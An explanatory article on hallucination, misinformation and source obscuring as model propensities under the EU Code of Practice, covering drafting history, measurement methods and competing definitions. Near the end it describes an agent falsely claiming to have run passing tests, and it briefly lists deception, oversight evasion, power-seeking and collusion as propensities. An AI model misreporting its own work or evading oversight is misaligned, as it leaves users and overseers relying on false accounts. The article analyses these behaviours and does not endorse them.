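# Hallucination, misinformation and source obscuring as model propensities under AI regulation

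## The entry in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists ten "model propensities", the fourth of which is "Tendency to 'hallucinate', to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information". The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A propensity is something a model tends to do, as distinct from something it can do. This one covers chatbots that state invented facts, repeat false claims or leave the user unable to tell where an answer came from.

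The item is point 4 of Appendix 1.3.2 in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the part of the Code about the most advanced models. The appendix is a non-exhaustive list of potential "systemic risk sources", meaning factors that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination. It sets no limit on how often a model may hallucinate. The item carries little legal weight by itself, and its effect depends on the Act, which predates the Code.

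### The law behind the Code

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. A company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a provider. All providers must adopt a copyright policy and, with exceptions for some open-source models, document their models. Article 55(1) also requires providers of models "with systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

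A model falls under these extra duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish directly, a model is presumed to have such capabilities under Article 51(2) once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision. Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale, so a single wrong answer clearly does not qualify.

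The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs drafted it with about 5 to 15 providers in mind, according to their statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The scope matters for point 4 because a smaller model may invent facts as often as the most advanced ones, but its provider would have no obligations under this part of the Code.

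Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, more than 1,400 participants took part, and there were over 1,600 written submissions. The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright cover all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security covers only the few whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission describes the Code as guidance that creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. It promises to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises for them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may also show compliance by other appropriate methods. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

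The term "sources" comes from the AI Act. Article 55(1)(b) obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources", and Article 56 provides for a code that identifies those sources where appropriate. A provider that does not sign the Code must therefore still assess the sources of any systemic risk its model poses, but it does not have to use the Code's list of possible sources, which includes hallucination.

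### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The Code of Practice sorts potential sources of risk under three headings: fourteen capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks; ten propensities, such as discriminatory bias; and thirteen affordances and other features of a model's configuration or setting, such as access to tools. The headings are meant to work together. For example, a model's tendency to invent drug doses is a propensity. How many patients an invented dose reaches depends on the number of end-users, and whether a doctor catches it depends on the level of human oversight, both of which are on the affordances list.

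The ten propensities, in brief, are:

1. misalignment with human intent;
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights;
3. a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive;
4. the tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources;
5. discriminatory bias;
6. lack of performance reliability;
7. lawlessness, meaning conduct without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's protected interests;
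8. "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to a change of goals, or "power-seeking";
9. "colluding" with other AI models or systems;
10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems.

Lack of performance reliability is probably the propensity closest to point 4. A model that answers a question correctly one day and makes up an answer to it the next is both unreliable and hallucinating. Unreliability is presumably the broader idea, since it would include failures that produce no false claim, such as a program that crashes or a task left half done.

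Deception, the example in point 3, is harder to separate from this entry. The same false sentence can be a mistake or a deception, depending on what produced it. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", without requiring intent, and give the evasion of oversight as one included case. A model that told every voter who asked the same wrong polling date would systematically produce false beliefs, so on a literal reading it would deceive, although most people would call this an error. The overlap matters little to a provider following the Code, because no propensity on the list has its own procedure, but it matters more to anyone designing a test, who has to decide which false statements to count.

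Point 4 also overlaps with an entry in the list of affordances, "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency". A model that gives no indication of where its claims come from could fall equally well under either entry.

### Three terms without definitions

The chapter's glossary has about 35 entries, among them "deception" and the ordinary word "including", but none for hallucination, misinformation or the obscuring of sources.

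Common usage partly supplies the missing definitions. A hallucination is a claim that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the reference it should be judged against. Misinformation is false or misleading information, regardless of intent. "Obscure" is the loosest term. It could describe a model that invents a reference, credits the wrong newspaper, or gives no source at all. Models answering from their training alone often name no source, so the broadest reading would mean that chatbots normally obscure sources, which the drafters probably did not intend.

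To resolve such doubts, the Code requires signatories to interpret the appendix in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, and following any guidance from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. This rule favours a narrow reading. For example, a tendency to misstate drug interactions might have a bearing on harm across the Union, but a wrong birth date for a minor poet does not, even though it is also a hallucination.

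"Hallucinate" is also in quotation marks, as are "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding", but "misinformation" is not. The drafters give no reason. They probably wanted to use words that usually describe minds without implying that a model has one. "Deceive" had no quotation marks in the first draft, gained them in the second, and lost them in the third, whose glossary defines deception. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the drafters using quotation marks for borrowed words that had not been defined.

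### From "confabulation" to point 4

The entry began as the single word "Confabulation" in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). In psychiatry, the term means filling gaps in memory with invented material that the speaker believes. The Commission published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December 2024 and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025.

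| Version | Heading of the list | Items | Wording of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Dangerous model propensities | 7 | Confabulation |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Model propensities | 9 | Tendency to "hallucinate" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Model propensities | 9 | Tendency to "hallucinate" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Model propensities | 10 | Tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information |

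The drafters therefore added misinformation and source obscuring between the third draft and the final chapter. The second and third drafts include notes on what changed and why, but the final chapter does not, so the reason for the addition can only be inferred.

Misinformation had a more prominent place in the first draft of the Code. That draft named "persuasion and manipulation" as a systemic risk, and the description included large-scale disinformation or misinformation, with loss of trust in the media among the examples. The second draft changed the risk to "large-scale, harmful manipulation" and dropped the word misinformation from the description. The final version of the risk concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, so false information that nobody spreads on purpose fits it poorly. Misinformation may have returned as a propensity so that the Code would still cover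 it once the named risk had narrowed to deliberate influence. The final text also keeps "false content" as one example of a risk for signatories to draw upon.

A note in the second draft suggests why the drafters dropped the word "dangerous". They said they had clarified that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" and belong in the analysis of risks. The note mentioned only capabilities, but the drafters removed the word from the list of propensities as well.

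The entry grew from one word to three tendencies between the first draft and the final text, but signatories' obligations regarding it shrank. Under the first draft, a provider that found a dangerous propensity on the path to a systemic risk would have had to supply indicators for it and sort it into tiers of severity, at least one of them intolerable without safeguards. Confabulation could therefore have had its own intolerable tier. In the final text, the tiers apply to each identified systemic risk. Providers who use tiers must define them in terms of capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities.

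### A risk source is not a risk

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory first compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses the relevant characteristics of those risks, including their sources, and considers point 4 as part of this analysis. It uses the analysis to decide which of the risks are systemic. The result always includes four specified risks, but hallucination is not one of them. Point 4 therefore neither classifies hallucination as a systemic risk nor requires signatories to test every advanced model for it.

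In the earlier example of the invented drug dose, the candidate risk is harm to public health. The tendency to hallucinate is a possible source of that harm, together with the number of users and the lack of a human check. If the provider concludes that the harm could be systemic, it has to analyse the risk, including through model evaluations. If it concludes otherwise, point 4 does not trigger any test. Even when evaluations are required, Measure 3.2 leaves the provider some choice, since they are to assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The provider might measure how often the model invents doses, or study what happens to the people who ask about them.

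The entry has some practical effect because signatories commit to considering the listed sources when they examine risks. The drafters define "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory can hardly argue that hallucination is not a propensity in the Code's sense. It can only argue that the tendency does not lead to a systemic risk in its own model. Whatever it decides, it commits under Measure 7.1 to giving the AI Office a high-level description of the model's propensities before the model goes on the market. Omitting hallucination from the description of a language model would be odd, but the measure does not name any specific propensity or require an error rate.

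## What a propensity is and how one can be measured

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes model propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", and the chapter's glossary does not define the term further. The description is reasonable, but nobody could test a model against it, because almost every model will show almost every behaviour under some conditions. For example, a chatbot that rarely invents references will still invent one if a novelist asks for a fake footnote.

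Evaluators can define a propensity more precisely as the probability that a model behaves in a given way in a given class of situations, written P(behaviour | situations). A claim about a propensity is incomplete until it specifies those situations. For example, a 10% hallucination rate would be impressive if the model were answering questions about obscure battles from memory, but alarming if it were summarising a two-page memo in its prompt.

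The chapter's glossary gives some of the conditions that such a claim should specify. One is the model version, since a single "model" may exist in many versions with different tools, safeguards or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Another is the system prompt, the instructions and context a model receives before the user types anything. The drafters also expect evaluations to have "external validity", so that results can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test. This is probably harder to achieve for a propensity than for a capability. Solving a difficult problem once in a laboratory shows that a model can do it, but how often a model makes things up in the laboratory may be quite different from how often it does so with actual users.

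The glossary also defines "model elicitation" as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities or propensities so that evaluators can measure the full range it is likely to reach. The purpose is clear for capabilities, because a weak prompt might hide what a model can do. It is less clear for propensities, because a sufficiently insistent prompt will make almost any model invent facts, so the most extreme rate is a poor guide to risk. It seems more useful to measure how often a model invents facts under ordinary instructions, and how much ordinary changes to those instructions affect that rate.

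### Where capability ends and propensity begins

Distinguishing capabilities from propensities is useful in practice because a model can be less capable overall than the most advanced models and still have dangerous tendencies. Vanschoren (2025) makes this point in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. General ability scores often do not measure these tendencies, so Vanschoren proposes using safety benchmarks as a "propensity filter". The AI Act's compute threshold does not measure propensities either.

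Hallucination, however, involves both capability and propensity. Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model has no record of the date but answers "1931". Its ignorance is a limit of capability, its readiness to answer is a propensity, and the error depends on both. If the bridge did open in 1931, an accuracy test counts the guess as a success, although the model behaved in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises hallucination research for relying on correctness in this way, and proposes judging whether a response was appropriate given the information available to the model.

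If two models lack the same information about bridges, one may hallucinate an answer while the other replies that it does not know. This is the simplest argument for treating the propensity to hallucinate as separate from a lack of knowledge.

It is stranger when a model has learned the correct date and still gives a false one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first asked each model trivia questions directly and attributed consistent failures to missing knowledge. When a model consistently answered a question correctly, they asked it again in prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and collected the questions it now got wrong.

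One check on this sorting used activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it produces an answer. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already encodes the right answer. It reduced hallucinations by up to 22% where the model had seemed to encode the answer, and by less than 8% where it had not. The difference supports the sorting, although 22% is modest if the model could have produced the right answer each time.

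Models also gave some of these false answers with high certainty, by the measures Simhi and colleagues used, so a filter that catches only hesitant answers would miss them. An earlier study, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), found that models with the same piece of knowledge went wrong on different questions, which suggests that the cause lies partly in the model. These errors are closer to "lack of performance reliability", the sixth propensity on the Code's list, because a shortage of knowledge does not explain them.

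### The objection from missing knowledge

A model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess, so better knowledge would reduce errors even if the model's readiness to guess stayed the same. This gives some force to the objection that there is no separate tendency to measure or regulate, because models mostly hallucinate when they do not know the answer, and more training data or a search tool will shrink the problem.

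Models that know about the same amount can differ greatly in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how well models can describe people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave descriptions that matched the entity for 38.80% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of all questions and abstained on about 31%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% and abstained on under 3%. Of the questions each model failed to get right, Llama hallucinated on about 49% and Gemma on about 96%.

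The spread is even wider among recent commercial models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on the same multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and the Gemini models did so about 6% of the time. The Claude models abstained on 36.1% to 48.5% of the questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. Differences in knowledge alone are unlikely to explain the 63-point gap between the two ChatGPT models.

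*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct test. Researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to withholding an answer, and strengthened it while asking the models questions that were subjective, ambiguous or about fast-changing facts. Abstention rose from between 0% and 44% to between 88% and 98%. When they steered the models in the opposite direction, abstention was at most 8%. The models' stored facts presumably stayed the same, so whether a model answers doesn't depend only on the facts it has stored.

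This reply to the objection is strong but incomplete, because abstaining at the right moment requires the capability to distinguish questions a model can answer from those it cannot. The Arctic test separates this capability from the tendency to abstain quite well. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, leaving no right answer, abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for just two of the eight models. The models therefore differed enormously in how often they abstained, but hardly any responded much to whether a right answer was available. A high abstention rate can show that a model is cautious without showing that it recognizes which questions it cannot answer.

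Missing knowledge is one cause of hallucination, and a model's tendency to answer anyway is another. Developers have some control over this tendency, because common training and scoring methods reward a lucky guess more than an admission of ignorance.

### How wording changes the rate

A model may guess under one system prompt and abstain under another. Both results can be accurate, because a propensity is a probability tied to a class of situations rather than a fixed trait, so its value can differ between the two prompts.

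Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried many wordings of trivia questions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took the questions that a model had got wrong and sorted them by its answers to other wordings:

| What happened under the other wordings | Instructions ask for an answer only | One instruction also allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer at least once | 62% | 64% |
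| Never right, uncertainty expressed at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Wrong and confident every time | 36% | 4% |

Adding one instruction thus removed nearly all the questions from the group of persistent, confident errors. This overstates the change, because a question left the group if a model expressed uncertainty under even one wording. Still, for most of these questions the models could express doubt but did not until a prompt allowed it. The instruction hardly affected the questions that a model could get right under another wording, which is consistent with those errors being a different kind of failure.

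Earlier turns in a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence that did not settle a question and varied how the conversation had introduced a possible answer. A confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 percentage points compared with no hint. A user who insisted on the claim raised gpt-oss's abstention by 41.3 points but barely affected Gemma. Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever the wording. The insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the study counted an inability to confirm as abstention, so social pressure may not have caused the rise.

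Companies that build products on a model often write their own system prompts, so a rate that the provider measured under one prompt may not hold in their products. The Code's list of risk sources partly covers this by including the use of a model for applications that do not match its propensities.

### A curve with two sides

A measure of the tendency to guess also has to account for how often a model declines questions it should answer. In a 50-item test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain reduced hallucination to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. The internal steering described above had a similar side effect. When it was set to increase abstention, a Llama model answered "Hey man, what's up?" by explaining that there was no prior conversation or context.

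Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, built this trade-off into a formula. They started from item response theory, a branch of statistics that testers use to work out people's abilities from their answers to questions of varying difficulty. For a capability, the probability that a test-taker succeeds on an item is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

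Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, someone one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and someone two units above it 88%. More ability never lowers the chance of success.

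Too much readiness to answer does hurt, and so does too little. The authors therefore gave each item a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, with an "ideal band" between them, and multiplied two logistic curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)).

Now θ is the model's level of the propensity, with 0 as neutral. One factor falls towards zero when the model has too little of the propensity, and the other when it has too much.

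A and a′ are corrections. Without them, a perfectly neutral model would succeed only 53% of the time on an item with the band [−1, 1] and slope 1, since each factor would equal 0.73. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that prefers red objects and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to failure, so the band is narrow. But a model without that preference should still succeed every time. They therefore made the slope steeper for narrow bands, with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band. They also set A = 1/σ(a′r)², which makes the peak equal 1.

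For the band [−1, 1] and slope 1, r is 1, a′ is about 2.72 and A is about 1.14. The formula then gives these values:

| Propensity θ | Factor for the lower limit | Factor for the upper limit | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.999 | 0.204 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.062 | 0.07 |

The curve is symmetrical, so a model at −2 does as badly as one at 2. At the edge of the band, the probability should ideally be 0.50, to match the meaning of difficulty in the ordinary capability formula. With slope 1, it always lies between 0.50 and 0.57, and it is furthest from 0.50 for a band of exactly this width. If the upper limit goes to infinity, its factor becomes 1, leaving the ordinary capability formula, so a capability can be treated as a propensity that is never too high.

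To measure a model's θ, evaluators give it many items, record which ones it gets right, and find the value of θ that makes this record most probable. They need to know each item's band beforehand. In this study, GPT-4.1 supplied the bands. It read each item with a scoring guide and judged at which levels, from −3 to +3, a test-taker would choose the right option more than half the time. The measurement therefore depends on GPT-4.1's judgement.

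### Ultracrepidarianism in twelve models

Of the four propensities in the study, the closest to hallucination is ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. A high value means answering when one does not know or is unsure, and a low value means holding back. The other three propensities are risk aversion, introversion and a preference for red over blue.

The test for it has 359 multiple-choice items. In one, the model plays an economics analyst, and a journalist asks how an experimental biomedical technology will affect financial markets. The model can offer a confident analysis, talk about inflation instead, or choose the correct answer, which is to admit that it lacks the expertise and recommend specialists. The band is [−3, +2], so only a model at the reckless extreme should usually fail.

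This item states what the analyst does not know and offers an admission of ignorance as one of the options. When a model actually hallucinates, usually nothing in the question points out the gap in its knowledge, so the model would have to detect it unaided. The scale therefore seems to measure a preference for caution in described scenarios, which may not extend to gaps in the model's own knowledge.

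Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models, among them GPT-4o, o1 and open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. All are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Each model took the test without a system prompt and then under seven graded prompts, from −3 (strongly in favour of holding back) to +3 (strongly in favour of answering). Without a prompt, the values ran from −0.71 for the reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B to +0.64 for a small Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Seven of the twelve were on the cautious side of zero. Six of the models, including those at both ends of the range, show how much the prompts mattered:

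| Model | Prompt at −3 | No prompt | Prompt at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning version) | −2.10 | −0.71 | +0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.64 | −0.57 | −0.18 |
| GPT-4o | −1.77 | −0.55 | +1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.72 | −0.17 | +1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.63 | +0.20 | +1.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | −0.97 | +0.64 | +0.69 |

The prompts moved GPT-4o's score by about 3.1 units, more than twice the 1.35-unit gap between the most and least cautious models without a prompt, so the choice of prompt can matter more than the choice of model for this propensity. Even a neutral prompt had an effect. GPT-4o scored −0.55 with no instruction and +0.22 when instructed to lean neither way. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below zero under every prompt, either because it resisted the instruction or because it was too weak to follow it.

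On the worked item with the band [−1, 1], the formula gives a success rate of about 0.82 for the least cautious of the twelve models and 0.77 for the most cautious. Their accuracy scores would be similar, although one fails by answering too readily and the other by holding back. Detecting this difference requires multiple items whose bands end at different points on both sides, which the method provides.

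### Whether propensities improve predictions

A measure of propensity is more useful if it helps predict where models will fail. To test whether propensity ratings help, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. One version used ratings of the question on 18 capabilities, such as logical reasoning. Another also used ratings of the propensities that the question called for.

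They compared the two by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gave a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The first comparison used 360 questions with accompanying texts, and half of the questions could not be answered from the text. Ultracrepidarianism should matter here, and adding it raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019. Under a neutral prompt, for example, the average rose from 0.673 to 0.689, which means the classifier would order about 16 more pairs of questions correctly out of every 1,000.

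A tougher comparison used six existing benchmarks, including law-school and college admission tests, that were not designed to measure propensities. It used a different set of twelve models and added three propensities at once: ultracrepidarianism, risk aversion and introversion. When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen in training, the average gain was 0.019 (p = 0.0068). A difference this large would be unlikely if the propensity ratings added nothing. Predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. On benchmarks the classifier had seen in training, the gain was 0.0015, which was not significant (p = 0.38).

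The result on unseen benchmarks is encouraging, because regulators and providers mostly need to know how a model will behave in untested settings. But the gain is small, and it is unclear how much of it is due to ultracrepidarianism. The classifier also used ratings of the questions, not each model's measured θ. The result therefore shows that questions differ in the propensities they call for, but not that a model's score on the ultracrepidarianism test predicts how often it will hallucinate.

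### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026 a team with some of the same members extended the method in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). They released scoring guides and test items for 28 propensities, and they cite the EU Code as one reason for measuring propensities. The list comes largely from psychology and is grouped under survival, needs, personality, influence and values. It includes altruism, competitiveness, need for power and the five main personality traits. Ultracrepidarianism, with 252 of the 8,376 items, is under influence, on the theory that someone who answers as if they were an expert is ultimately trying to please or impress. That may be true of people, but it is a doubtful explanation of why a language model gets a date wrong.

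GPT-4o wrote the items, each with an intended band. GPT-5.1 then assigned each item a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and for 83.2% the lower and upper limits each differed by at most one level. Agreement was worst where the intended band ended at neutral (0). Only 8.8% of items with an intended band of [−3, 0] matched exactly, mostly because GPT-5.1 extended the band above zero.

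A difference of one level matters because all twelve models in the earlier study scored within one level of zero when they had no system prompt. The least cautious model scored +0.64. On an item with the band [−3, 0] and slope 1, the formula gives it a 25% chance of success. If the upper limit is +1 instead, the chance is 69%. If such errors all run in the same direction, they could shift a model's estimated propensity by as much as the differences between models, and averaging over many items would not remove them.

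Romero and colleagues say they checked only internal consistency. There is no independent record of the right bands to compare with, and they did not estimate any model's propensities, so their battery of instruments still needs testing.

### What the scales leave out

Neither study measures hallucination directly, because the tested model picks one of three options instead of writing an answer in its own words. It therefore can't invent the details that make a hallucination convincing. Both studies also used static models in single exchanges, and both teams leave agents and longer interactions to future work. This is a considerable gap, because earlier turns strongly affected abstention in the study of search agents.

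Misinformation is also missing from the 28 propensities. A model that repeats a popular myth may not be going beyond what it learned in training, so a low score for ultracrepidarianism would not rule out repeating myths. Vanschoren lists TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, among benchmarks for harmful manipulation. This suggests that it is not yet settled where such tests belong in assessing systemic risk.

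Neither study has a scale for source obscuring, and it would be hard to cover with a single one. Leaving out sources fits the two-sided curve fairly well, because a model can cite too little or add unnecessary references to a simple answer. Inventing sources does not fit, because the right amount is zero and only the upper limit would matter. An evaluator would also have to check whether each cited work exists and supports the claim, which a multiple-choice item cannot do.

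## What counts as a hallucination and why models produce them

How often a model hallucinates depends partly on what evaluators count as a hallucination, and the word's meaning has changed several times. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces it to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for anything in a summary that the source did not support, even if it was true. For example, if an article about a company does not mention where the company is based, a summary that adds the correct city contains a hallucination in this sense.

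Chatbots often answer without any source document, so the meaning of "hallucination" broadened again. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". In many recent papers, the term means a fluent statement that is factually wrong.

Faithfulness means agreement with a given source, and factuality means agreement with the world. The two can conflict. If an old textbook lists Pluto as the ninth planet, a summary that repeats this is faithful but not factual, and silently correcting it would fix the factual error but make the summary unfaithful.

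Research on summaries also distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source and may be true. The meaning of "extrinsic" has since shifted. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses it for statements that are wrong about the real world. The correct city in the summary is an extrinsic hallucination in the older sense but not in the newer one.

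These differences make results hard to combine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

### Confabulation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation", which its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. NIST also includes output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier output in the same context. A chatbot that suggests a peanut sauce to a user who asked for nut-free recipes would therefore be confabulating, even if everything it wrote about the sauce were true.

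NIST notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because these terms attribute human characteristics to software. "Confabulation", which the first draft of the EU Code also used, has the same problem because it is a psychiatric term. But it is probably a better description, because a language model that makes up a date is filling a gap rather than perceiving something that is not there, as a person who hallucinates does.

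Some researchers define confabulation more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* defines it as an answer given without enough knowledge, which tends to change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question. A model that gives the same wrong date every time would confabulate by NIST's definition but probably not by this one. A common way to detect made-up answers, asking twice and comparing, would miss that error.

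### A definition with four parts

Liu and colleagues argue that the competing definitions share a structure, and that much of the confusion comes from leaving parts of it unstated. On their account, an evaluator has to specify four things:

- a reference world W, which fixes what is true for the purposes of the test, such as a source document, a database or the state of a web page;
- a view V, the part of that world that the model can see;
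- a conflict policy P, which settles what prevails when sources disagree;
- a truth function T, which labels each claim true, false or unknown.

The evaluator splits the model's output into separate claims and checks each one. For an input x, the output contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c, given W and P.

In one of their examples, a model answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize. The answer is therefore a hallucination, even though the model had no access to the reference world and had to rely on its training.

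Another example shows why the conflict policy matters. A prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Liu and colleagues pose this as a puzzle, and their definition resolves it once the evaluator picks a policy:

| Claim | The passage overrides outside knowledge | Real-world facts override the passage |
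|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | Unknown | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |
| Verdict on the model's reply | Hallucination | No hallucination |
| Alternative reply: Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | True | False |

The passage and the question are the same in both columns, but what counts as a hallucination depends on whether the passage or real-world facts take precedence. Under the first policy the model has contradicted its source, while under the second it is right and the answer a summarisation researcher would expect is the hallucination. A claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is therefore hard to interpret unless its authors say which policy they used.

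### Difficult cases

Hedged claims fit the definition poorly. Suppose a model says a bridge "probably" opened in 1931, when it opened in 1935. Liu and colleagues don't want evaluators to treat this as a plain claim that it opened in 1931, but their definition excludes vague hedges. They would include a falsifiable statement such as "70% likely", although one wrong date doesn't show that 70% was the wrong figure. An evaluator would have to collect many claims the model rated 70% likely and check whether about 70% of them were true.

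Yona and colleagues offer a simpler rule, which counts an error as a hallucination only if the model states it without appropriate qualification. Because a model could satisfy this rule by hedging every answer, they also want each hedge to match the model's uncertainty about that answer. They define this uncertainty by how likely the model is to give conflicting answers if asked again.

True but unsupported claims are a bigger problem for Liu and colleagues' definition. If a summary adds a company's city and the article does not mention it, the article neither confirms nor contradicts the claim, so the claim is "unknown". Their definition counts only false claims as hallucinations, so it excludes this addition, which the researchers on summaries would include. The definition therefore does not quite cover all the earlier ones, although Liu and colleagues say it does. An evaluator could make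 the addition count as a hallucination again by stipulating that whatever the article omits is false, but would then be labelling a true statement false.

The same rule does not count some inventions as hallucinations. In another of their examples, a user asks about Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, and the model makes up a capital and a population of two million. The capital is false, because a retrieved document states that Freedonia has none, but the population is merely unknown. If the model had made up only the population, its answer would contain no hallucination under this rule. The common usage that also counts unsupported claims seems better suited to regulation, because people can rely on an invented figure whether or not anyone can refute it.

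Fiction is easier to evaluate. If a user asks for a story about a detective in Oslo, the detective's existence is not a claim about the real world, so the evaluator does not need to check it. The evaluator can use the earlier parts of the story as the reference world. If the detective has a sister in the first chapter and no siblings in the third, the model has hallucinated.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, can also make false claims about their own work. The reference world for these claims is the agent's environment, including the record of what it did. An agent that reports "I ran the tests and they all pass" without running them has made a false claim, even if the tests would pass. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of code hallucinations in 17 models, found that 43% of the hallucinations would compile and run "with only a false claim to give them away",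 so a user who checked only whether the program ran would miss them.

The agent's report also shows an inconsistency in the framework. The report is false, so it is a hallucination by the formal definition. But Liu and colleagues also limit the word to mistaken beliefs about the world, and they exclude errors by a model that registers its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Under this narrower definition, an evaluator would have to examine the agent's internal state before calling the report a hallucination, which is usually impractical. The narrower definition would also exclude many ordinary hallucinations if, as a widely cited theory holds, models produce them because training rewards confident guesses.

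### Errors in the base model

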